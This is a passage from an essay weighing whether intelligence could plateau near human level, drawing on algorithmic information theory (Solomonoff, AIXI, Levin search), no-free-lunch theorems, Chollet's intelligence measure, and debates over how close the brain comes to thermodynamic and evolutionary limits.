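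Solomonoff accepted this and called his method a "gold standard" for comparing practical ones. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with solving a Rubik's cube, which never needs more than 20 moves, although human solvers use far more. Unlike a solver's extra moves, a real learner's shortfall from Solomonoff induction can't be measured, because nobody can calculate the ideal score in general.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that might be generating its surroundings, giving shorter ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and by that definition AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. This is partly because their measure weights environments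 by simplicity, just as AIXI does. AIXI is impossible to compute. Hutter designed a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps, but it needs about t × 2^l steps, and 2^l is already about 10³⁰ when l is 100.

### Optimal up to a constant

Some procedures that a computer can run are also optimal in a technical sense. In 1973 Leonid Levin published one for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving each ℓ-bit program a 2^−ℓ share of the computer's time, and checks whatever each program prints. If some ℓ-bit program can find and check an answer in time t, Levin's search takes at most 2^ℓ × t. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so computer scientists call the search optimal up to a constant factor.

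A program of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen typed characters. If it solves a problem in one second, Levin's search is only guaranteed to solve that problem within about 10³⁰ seconds, which is nearly three trillion times the age of the universe. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes the same search as the optimal way to approximate Solomonoff induction, so the same difficulty applies to learning.

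Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time listing mathematical proofs, looking for any that show a program to be correct and to finish within a certain time. It spends another tenth working out those time limits, and the rest running the fastest program found so far. For any program p that provably solves the problem, the total time is at most

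5 × (time limit for p) + d × (time needed to calculate that limit) + c

where d and c do not depend on the size of the problem. Hutter applies this to multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, which takes about n³ steps by the school method and about n^2.81 by the best method he cites. If a much faster method exists and someone could in principle prove that it works, Hutter's algorithm will find it unaided and then run at most five times slower.

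The extra computation has moved into the constant c, which is at least 40 × 2^(L+1) for a proof of L bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, makes c larger than 10³⁰². A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10³⁶ by now. Hutter warns that the usual notation for constants can be severely misleading, because it does not distinguish 10⁴² from 1. An algorithm can therefore be optimal up to a constant and still leave room to reduce computation by 30 or 300 orders of magnitude.

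Levin's search is short, general and, in this technical sense, already perfect. Almost everything that makes one practical program better than another is in the constant factor that the theory ignores. Brute-force self-improvement has the same limitation. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a system that tries every possible source code up to some length and keeps a version that it can prove is better. The paper calls this theoretically optimal but infeasible in practice. It also discusses a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to itself. The program might become 20 per cent faster the first time, 3 per cent the second, and soon not at all. By then it has made every improvement its methods can produce, but a much faster program may still exist.

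The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some well-defined problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every program that solves one of them, there is another that is much faster. Hutter's algorithm avoids this result only because it excludes programs that nobody can prove correct. Blum's problems are artificial, so they do not show that useful work can speed up forever.

### Whether a simple predictor can be powerful

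Solomonoff induction is a simple method of prediction, but no computer can run it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that no computable method can be both simple and comparably powerful. This weakens one possible argument for a plateau, that intelligence is a single simple algorithm that engineers can perfect.

His proof starts with any predictor. A second program runs this predictor and prints the opposite of each digit it guesses, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence it prints is about as simple as the predictor. For example, a predictor of 1,000 bits must fail on some sequence that a program of roughly 1,000 bits can generate. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits itself.

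No computable predictor is therefore the best possible, since a more complex one could learn everything it learns and more. This counts against the comparison with a ball that engineers can make perfectly round. But Legg also proved that one fixed, short predictor will eventually learn any sequence whose digits a program can produce reasonably quickly (the nth digit within 2^n steps). The sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute, so they probably matter little in the real world.

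Legg's short predictor would not be useful either. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes to about 10⁶⁰ steps after 100 digits. To run faster, a practical predictor needs built-in or learned knowledge about which patterns to try first, which makes it more complex. Modern neural networks fit this description. The code that trains a large language model is short, but the trained model contains billions of numbers or more, and most of its skill is in those numbers. Even if researchers perfected the code, the trained model could go on improving.

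In the same paper, Legg also proved that beyond some level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, powerful predictors exist but a given formal system cannot prove that any particular one is that powerful. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. A self-improving AI would face the same limit. It would have to build and test its candidates, because it could not rely on mathematics to show in advance which one learns the most.

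### No free lunch

Another famous theorem appears on both sides of this debate. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search a finite set of options for a good one. Each option has one of finitely many possible values, and an algorithm learns a value only by trying that option. If f stands for one assignment of values to all the options, and d for the list of values that an algorithm has seen after m different tries, then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂

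Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum covers every possible f. So if every assignment is equally likely, all algorithms do equally well on average, by any standard based on the values found. Running time does not count, nor do repeated tries of the same option.

If three boxes each may or may not contain a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order you open the boxes in, you will find a coin by the first box in four of the arrangements, by the second in six and by the third in seven, so no strategy beats any other. But if you learn that the left-hand box is always empty, starting there is a mistake.

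*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states that this equality holds for a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values among the options always gives a problem in the same set. Few sets meet this condition. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements meet it. With ten boxes, 2,047 out of about 10³⁰⁸ do.

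Chollet used the theorem in 2017 to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Towell has since used it against Chollet's own optimality bound. He argues that a learner can be optimal only for some range of problems, and that human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of about seven people or planning about seven steps. He concludes that the theorem "guarantees" that people are poor at kinds of problems that evolution never tested. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem guarantees only that a learner that does well on some problems does worse on others, and those others could all be patternless problems that nobody ever meets.

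Better evidence for Towell's view comes from experiments that Chollet himself cites, which show that people can be close to optimal on one problem and far from it on a similar one. People quickly find a route close to the shortest one through a small number of points on a page. But when they have to find the longest route through the same kind of layout, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

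The usual reply to the no-free-lunch argument is that the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share much structure, and that the built-in assumptions of neural networks suit it well. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with coins in MIRI's reply to Chollet. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (heads seen + 1) ÷ (tosses seen + 2), adapts to a coin with any bias. But after ten rounds of heads, tails, tails, it gives the next toss only a 34 per cent chance of being heads, while a person would recognise the pattern and be almost sure of heads. A Solomonoff inductor would recognise any pattern that a short program can produce.

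In a structured world, then, some learners are more general than others, and people are not at the top of Yudkowsky's ranking. The reply also supports the first premise, because if reality is one particular distribution of problems, some way of learning could be best for it. But neither the ranking nor Yudkowsky's examples show whether the gap between people and the best possible learner is small or enormous.

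### Chollet's formula for intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, turned his idea of intelligence as a conversion ratio into a formula. Leaving out some weights, a learner's score on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A learner's intelligence is an average over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet measures everything except skill relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the learner starts with. Experience is the relevant new information the learner receives in training, relative to that same length. If a slow learner needs to see the same information twice, that information counts twice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest program's information that is missing from both the learner's prior knowledge and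 the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

For example, suppose the shortest good program for a task is 1,000 bits long and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. One learner starts with 200 of the bits and picks up the other 800 the first time it sees them. Its prior knowledge is 0.2 and its experience is 0.8, so its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4 times its skill. A second learner with the same start needs 1,800 bits of experience to reach the same skill. Its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2 times its skill, so it is half as intelligent on this task.

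Chollet does not derive a maximum for this score, but the example suggests one. If a learner can only have information that it started with or received, prior knowledge and experience must add up to at least 1. The first learner has reached that limit, so no other could beat 0.4 on the same task at the same skill. This is not a proof, since a learner might find a different program that also works, or guess well, but it makes Chollet's optimality bound plausible for the use of information. The bound does not cover computing time or energy, which Chollet discusses but leaves out of the formula, so a learner that took a billion years to think about each example could still get the top score.

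Nobody has measured how far people are below this maximum, because every quantity in the formula except skill depends on the length of a shortest program, which is impossible to compute in general. Chollet's practical substitute is a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Someone taking the test sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects each pair, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. Towell gives the average human score as about 85 per cent. This score counts solved puzzles and does not show whether people could have solved them with less information, so the missing 15 per cent does not measure their distance from the optimum. Chollet also chose puzzles that people can solve, so ARC cannot show what else a better learner might be able to solve.

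When Chollet published the formula, he wrote that there was "no *a priori* reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound", and that engineers might build systems that generalise better than people or over a wider range of tasks. His later view that smart people are close to the bound, though not quite at it, may be right, but it does not follow from his formula.

### Whether people can already understand everything

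The physicist David Deutsch has a different argument that human minds are already as general as minds can be. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human understanding became universal in a similar way, so that people can in principle create and grasp any explanation that any being could. In his view, a superintelligent AI might think faster and remember more, but people could understand any idea it had, and they could use technology to extend their own speed and memory.

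No theorem establishes universality for people as Turing's work does for computers, and Chollet rejects the idea in his 2019 paper. He considers human minds highly specialised, and says that pooling many people or giving them tools makes them more general but not universal. Even if Deutsch is right, universality concerns what a mind could eventually work out, not how quickly. A 1950s computer and a modern AI chip can run the same programs if they have enough memory, but the chip is roughly a trillion times faster. A person with a pencil could also carry out the 10²⁵ operations that Cannell estimated for training GPT-4, but at one operation a second it would take about 300 quadrillion years.

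Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives a less extreme example. A person in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure and temperature are related. Deutsch could answer that the person was able to learn the physics, as people later did. But discovering it took centuries. If an AI could make discoveries like that in weeks, it would solve problems that human-level minds would not solve in any practical amount of time, even though both were universal.

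### Why theory cannot show that people are near the bound

The mathematics supports a ceiling on how much a learner can get from data, but it doesn't show how far below that ceiling humans are. There is also no general method for proving that a program is the shortest one that generates the given data, although finding a shorter one proves that it isn't.

A machine that reached human skill with a tenth of the data and the same starting knowledge would prove that people need at least ten times as much data as the best possible learner. If every attempt to build such a machine failed, that would be some evidence that people are near the limit, but not proof, because the best learner might be one that nobody has thought of. Researchers can calculate the ideal for a small problem with fixed assumptions, such as estimating the bias of a coin, and see how close people come. They cannot do this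 for learning in general, so the claim that people are near the limit has to rest on evidence about actual brains and machines.

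## How close the brain is to physical limits

Since mathematics cannot show how near people are to the best possible learner, the second premise of the plateau argument needs evidence from real brains. Their hardware is the easiest part to test, because physics sets a minimum energy for one basic step of computing and physiologists know how much energy a brain uses. Efficient brains also have an obvious advantage, because an animal that could think equally well on less energy would need less food. *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that the human brain makes up roughly 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy, and closer to 50 per cent in infants.

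### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Erasing means setting the bit to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, and because the second law of thermodynamics does not let the total number of possible states fall, the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. The minimum is

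E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A colder computer would pay less.

The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, though Cannell uses a figure of 10 in *Brain Efficiency*, a long and detailed argument that the brain is efficient. Ten watts would be enough for about 3.4 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second in total, with each synapse active about once every two seconds. That works out to about 34 million erasures per operation.

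Measurements of metabolism lead to a similar figure. In *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, Karbowski (2012) calculated that the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel for cells, per synapse per second. One molecule supplies roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, enough for about 34 erasures. Each synapse therefore gets enough energy for 11 to 19 million erasures over two seconds.

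The brain uses enough energy per synaptic operation to erase 34 million bits at the physical minimum, but nobody has counted how many bits a synapse actually erases. The brain would be using 34 million times the minimum energy if each operation needed only one erasure, and would be perfectly efficient if each needed 34 million. Cannell and his critics disagree about how many erasures within that range an operation requires.

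### Cannell's estimate

Cannell argues that a useful computer must use far more energy per bit than Landauer's minimum, because random heat motion can flip a bit that holds so little energy. At body temperature, that minimum is a little under 0.02 electronvolts (eV), a unit for very small energies. By Cannell's figures, a switch that uses 0.02 eV gives the wrong result 49 per cent of the time. The error rate falls to about 1 per cent at 0.1 eV, and errors are extremely rare at 1 eV.

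Sending signals along the brain's wiring also takes energy. Cannell treats a wire, or an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output), as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile must use the energy of one fairly reliable bit to pass a signal on, or roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. His figures imply that the brain contains about a million kilometres of wiring, carrying an average of 10 bits a second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1 watt, or about 0.1 watts if the signals can be slower or less reliable.

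The synapses need a similar amount. Cannell thinks that a typical operation is roughly a multiplication, in which the synapse scales an incoming signal by its own strength. It does this in analogue form, using a quantity of charged particles to represent a number. Random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so to tell 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision), a synapse needs N to be at least 256², or about 65,000. Cannell's figure is about 100,000, and he notes that a similar number of ions cross the membrane when a real synapse fires. At a little under 0.1 eV each, the particles for all the brain's synapses would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

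The general principle has support in neuroscience. Schreiber and colleagues (2002) describe how the random behaviour of single signalling molecules limits the information they can transmit. A cell can average out the randomness with more molecules, but each one uses energy.

Together, the wiring and the synapses need between 0.2 and 2 watts, so a brain that uses 10 is between 5 and 50 times above the minimum. Cannell concludes that the brain is probably within "an OOM or so" (an order of magnitude) of the limit for its size. That description fits comfortably only if the minimum is in the upper half of his range. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits of precision, because each bit multiplies the number of particles by four. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse in one brain region at around 5 bits, which would take about 1,000 particles, a 64th as many as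 8 bits. He replies that synapses vary and that the few precise ones use most of the energy. This is plausible, but it means that the answer depends on how precision varies among synapses, which nobody has measured across the brain.

### How much work a synapse has to do

Yudkowsky had put the brain much further from the limit. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes him as estimating that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient" than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. His reason is that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. Applied to a budget of 34 million erasures per synaptic operation, his estimate implies that only about 70 should be needed.

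In April 2023, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed each part of Cannell's calculation in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, arguing that the brain is far from those limits. A computer does need more energy to hold a bit reliably, but in principle it can recover nearly all of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Physics also doesn't require the multiplier to be analogue. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so the minimum energy needed to multiply them digitally is less than 16 × 0.02 eV, or 0.32 eV. Cannell's analogue version needs about 6,000 eV, more than 18,000 times as much.

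Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. Brains and today's chips both work this way. A reversible computer would recover that energy, but such machines may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This matters for the plateau argument because a limit on conventional machines applies only to one technology, and a self-improving AI might find another. DaemonicSigil's minimum is sound physics, but nobody knows how to build a fast, compact multiplier that comes anywhere near it.

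Two days after DaemonicSigil's post, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky asked how a synapse could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit when it releases about 10,000 molecules to send one signal and then has to pump them all back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it in response to experience. He said that a digital circuit for all this would take 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least 1 eV, plus about ten times as much energy for the wires between them.

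At the top of that range, each operation would use a million eV and the brain would need about 16 watts, more than the 10 watts it is assumed to use. The transistor count therefore can't be the minimum needed for the job. It shows only that a synapse is remarkably compact by the standards of electronics.

Another participant in the prize thread questioned the comparison because imitating a synapse may take much more arithmetic than thinking requires. Similarly, a computer might need 10¹⁵ operations a second to simulate the particles of gas in a box, but the gas is not computing anything. Cannell answered that artificial neural networks, which do learn and solve problems, also need connections with several bits of precision. This is fair evidence that the multiplications are useful, although it comes from one family of designs.

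*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, by the physicist Steven Byrnes, examines the energy that chips lose in their wiring. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a chip that uses 500 millivolts for both purposes loses several hundred thousand times more energy in its wires than it has to. Laboratories have demonstrated some ways around the mismatch, but Byrnes doesn't expect them to reach commercial chips soon. On his account, the wiring loss that Cannell treats as a limit of conventional electronics is a difficult engineering problem.

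The contest drew more than 100 technical comments. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel explained that he judged them on whether they made new and substantial arguments. He had said from the start that he would not rule on who was right, so the prize clarified the disagreement but did not settle it.

### What counts as an operation

Scientists who have made the same comparison outside this debate disagree even more widely. Georgiev and colleagues, in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), count one operation each time a voltage sensor moves in an ion channel, a protein pore that lets charged particles into and out of a neuron. This gives the cortex 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second and puts it right at Landauer's limit. But counting every molecular event as computing would make any machine look perfectly efficient.

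Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* describes a model by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo in which the brain uses 1.26 times the minimum energy physically possible. In the model, the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, about 60,000 times Cannell's count of synaptic operations. The estimate comes from simulated groups of neurons, and no experiment has yet shown that real brains compute the way they do in the model.

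*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) compares the brain's energy use with Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and gets very different results depending on what counts as a computation. A detailed electrical simulation takes about 1.2 million FLOP a second for each synapse. If each FLOP erases one bit, Sandberg calculates that the brain is 16.6 times above the limit. He used a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one, and correcting it lowers the result to about 7. If each nerve impulse is instead a single yes-or-no decision, the brain is about 11 orders of magnitude above the limit. He also mentions a simpler model that reproduces the right behaviour with 13 FLOP where the detailed one takes 1,200. Using the simpler model would make the same neuron look about 90 times less efficient.

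| What counts as one operation | Energy used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| A movement of the sensor in an ion channel (Georgiev and colleagues) | about 1 |
| One FLOP in a detailed simulation of a synapse (Sandberg, corrected) | about 7 |
| An analogue 8-bit multiplication at a synapse (Cannell) | about 100 |
| A digital 8-bit multiplication at a synapse (DaemonicSigil) | about 2 million or more |
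| A yes-or-no decision for each nerve impulse (Sandberg, corrected) | about 70 billion |

The two multiplication rows assume 10 watts and 10¹⁴ operations a second, and leave out the wiring. David Wolpert, who has worked on the physics of computing, told Open Philanthropy in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that the brain's heavy energy use suggests evolution has optimised it for efficiency, but that too little is known about how it computes even to state the problem precisely. Until more is known, any claim that the brain is "near the thermodynamic limit" depends as much on how its computation is described as on the brain itself.

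### Where the energy goes

Biologists are more confident about how the brain uses its energy. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of grey matter's energy goes to cell upkeep and holding neurons at their resting voltage, about 16 per cent to nerve impulses, and about 44 per cent to transmission across synapses. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel said that most of what happens in the brain produces heat but has nothing to do with computing, so he expects the brain to do far less computation than Landauer's limit would permit.

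Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) estimated that a neuron uses more than 10⁸ times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for transforming its inputs. They attributed 99.998 per cent of the energy used to communication, including communication within the neuron, and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation runs close to the best that physics permits.

If almost all of a neuron's energy goes on communication, a machine with better wires might save most of that energy. But engineers have the same problem, and in some respects theirs is worse. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures for chips in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory takes 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this energy use by storing each connection strength in the synapse that uses it. Cannell's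 argument is strong here, since a layout that keeps memory and computation together is hard to improve on for a machine with so little power.

### How thin and how long the wires can be

The brain's wiring is also close to its minimum thickness. According to *Role of noise in neurons* (2007), a report on work by Aldo Faisal and Simon Laughlin, a cubic millimetre of cortex holds up to 4 kilometres of axon, averaging 0.3 micrometres in diameter. Thinner axons would save space and energy but would also misfire.

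Ion channels open and close partly at random. A thick axon has enough channels for this randomness to average out, but in a thin one, a few chance openings can change the voltage enough to set off an impulse that no other neuron caused. In *Axon size matters*, Faisal, Laughlin and John White found in simulations that the rate of these false impulses rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* gives their critical diameter for the main type of neuron in the mammalian cortex as 0.15 micrometres. The average cortical axon is therefore only about twice as thick as the thinnest usable one, and thinning it to the critical diameter would still leave a quarter of its volume. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) showed that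 channel noise also disturbs genuine impulses in axons thinner than 0.5 micrometres.

This is some of the best evidence that the brain is near a physical limit, because it depends on the properties of a known part rather than on a theory of what thinking requires. But the limit applies to axons, not to metal wires, which have no ion channels. The narrowest wires in advanced chips are roughly a tenth as wide as the critical diameter.

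Making the brain larger would also create a wiring problem. If it doubled in width, height and depth, signals would take twice as long to cross it unless they travelled twice as fast. In axons with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, so to keep the crossing time the same, the long-distance axons would have to be twice as thick as well as twice as long. Each would then take up eight times the volume. The whole brain would also have eight times the volume, so these axons would fill about the same share of it if their number stayed the same. But a brain that size would have room for many more neurons, and if they all needed long-distance connections, the wiring would crowd out the neurons.

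*Beyond scaling* (2026) describes how white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows faster than the brain as a whole, until the demands of communication prevent further growth. Karbowski similarly argued in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* (2003) that larger brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size, energy use and delays. Evolution therefore could not have made people much more intelligent simply by enlarging the same design, at least not without diminishing returns.

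The fastest axons carry impulses at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres. An electronic signal moving at half the speed of light covers 150 kilometres in the same time. A machine the size of a city could therefore have the same internal delays as a human brain.

### What a larger energy budget allows

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional computer can do the brain's work on much less than 10 watts, a data centre can use far more power than a brain. One megawatt is 50,000 times the brain's 20 watts, enough to run the equivalent of 50 brains on chips a thousand times less efficient than neurons. Heat and energy limits don't prevent the owner from building a second data centre, whereas a person cannot carry a second brain. Byrnes pointed out in the prize thread that a human-level AI using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still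 cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour.

Cannell replied that energy would still limit the number of such systems. The world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, so if all of it went to AIs that used 20 kilowatts each, there could be at most 250 million of them. That would constrain an economy run by inefficient machines, but it does not limit how capable any one of them can be.

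The figures in *Brain Efficiency* also leave room for much faster thinking. It estimates that a brain-like computer running about a thousand times faster than a real brain would need around 10 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that computer could do nearly three years of thinking in a day for $24 of electricity. *Brain Efficiency* presents the power demand as a reason evolution kept brains slow, since no animal could find enough food or shed the heat. An AI company could supply the power and cooling.

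Hardware efficiency matters to how an AI might grow. Cannell reasons that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude after matching it. If the brain is already close to the limit, most of the easy gains in energy efficiency will be gone by the time AI reaches human level, which would weaken the case for a sudden jump based on better chips. People could still use more chips, and the limit has very little bearing on the algorithms that run on them.

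A brain made of energy-efficient components can still be very inefficient at a particular task. Sandberg observes that a person takes about an hour to sort a thousand items, while a computer takes a few microseconds. In an hour, a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer that drew 100 watts for a full millisecond, far longer than it needs, would use 0.1 joules, or 720,000 times less, even if each of its operations wasted far more energy than a synapse does. Sorting is an unfair test of a brain, though, because brains evolved for other work.

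Cannell agreed in the prize thread that how well a system uses its operations is a matter of software and architecture, not hardware. He still thinks the two are connected, because the same process refined the brain's components and its learning algorithms over the same period. In the passage Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky says that neurons are much older than the biological software for general intelligence, so evolution has had far less time to improve the software.

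## Whether evolution has already found the best design for intelligence

Efficient neurons would be of little use in a badly designed brain, so the second premise of the plateau argument also requires the brain's design, meaning how its neurons connect and learn, to be close to the best possible. Cannell thinks it is, mainly because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search for better designs and repeatedly produced similar brains. But evolution selected for intelligence only as far as it helped animals leave descendants.

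### Large brains that evolved separately

The common ancestor of primates, elephants and whales was a small mammal with a small brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes how large brains then evolved independently several times, in most orders of mammals (*In the Light of Evolution*, 2013).

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, planning and much else, also looks similar across areas and species. Its neurons form columns that run down from the surface. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman writes in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) that primates enlarged their cortex mainly by adding more columns and changed the columns themselves only slightly. One area of cortex can also learn the work of another. When Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the area that normally handles hearing, the ferrets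 learned to see with it. These findings would make sense if the cortex runs one general learning algorithm that evolution found long ago and reused.

However, mammals inherited their cortex from that common ancestor. Primates, elephants and whales each evolved a larger one, but none evolved it independently, so the fact that they share it is weak evidence that no better design exists. More distantly related animals make a better test. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin argue in *Why a Bigger Brain?* that insect and mammal brains have followed the same rules through half a billion years of separate evolution. Both send only the information they need, send it at the lowest acceptable rate, and keep their wires short. These rules save space and energy. In the retina, for example, doubling the rate at which a nerve cell sends information more than doubles the space and energy it needs. A fly and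 a mouse would both have to save space and energy in these ways whatever learning algorithm they used.

Birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's, yet crows and parrots solve some problems about as well as apes do, so evolution has converged at least in ability. But *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. The primate brain is therefore not the most compact design that evolution has produced.

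Large mammal brains also differ more on the inside than their appearance suggests. In 1980 anatomists reported about 147,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex in several species. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found about 11,000 in an African elephant, 80,000 in people and 123,000 in squirrel monkeys. The elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. It may need them to control its trunk and process very low-pitched calls. Its cortex had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. Evolution can make a brain large without making it good at abstract reasoning, so the fact that several lineages evolved large brains does not mean that each of them reached human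 intelligence.

### Combining sight and touch

For a simple enough task, researchers can calculate the best possible performance and compare people with it. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four volunteers to judge the height of a simulated raised bar, about 55 millimetres tall, by looking at it, feeling it between finger and thumb, or doing both. The volunteers saw the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots in a mirror, while two motorised devices pushed back against their fingers where its edges would have been.

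On each trial, a volunteer examined two bars for a second each and said which was taller. Ernst and Banks used the answers to work out a threshold, roughly the smallest difference that a volunteer could detect reliably. The threshold was about 8.5 per cent of the bar's height, or 4.7 millimetres, by touch alone and 4 per cent by sight alone. Scattering the dots in depth could raise the threshold for sight to 20 per cent.

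An ideal statistician would use both senses and give more weight to the more precise one. If T is the threshold for each sense, the best weight for sight is

T_touch² ÷ (T_sight² + T_touch²)

and touch gets the rest. The rounded thresholds lead to these predictions:

| Picture | Threshold by sight | Threshold by touch | Best weight for sight | Best threshold with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.2 mm | 4.7 mm | 82% | 2.0 mm |
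| Noisiest | 11 mm | 4.7 mm | 15% | 4.3 mm |

In the combined test, Ernst and Banks secretly made the two senses disagree by up to 6 millimetres. If a bar looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52, an ideal observer should judge it to be about 57 with a clear picture and 53 with the noisiest one. The volunteers relied less on sight and more on touch as the picture got noisier, much as the formula predicts, and their thresholds with both senses were close to the best possible. Because the noise changed unpredictably between trials, they must have adjusted the weights within the one second they had. None noticed the mismatch.

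The result is impressive, but the standard is narrow. Ernst and Banks calculated the best use of the signals that a person's own eyes and fingers provide, so someone with poor senses could still meet the standard. A cheap ruler would be far more accurate than a person. The ideal method is also just a weighted average of two numbers, which a pocket calculator can work out. We can infer little from this about how well people solve problems where nobody knows the best method, or where it would take too long to carry out.

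### Where people fall short of the ideal

Results like this led many researchers to describe human perception as close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, gathered the evidence against that view and found departures from the ideal in virtually every class of perceptual task. In one experiment they reanalysed, 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer, although both were equally likely to be right. Averaging over a group can hide such errors because people's biases cancel out.

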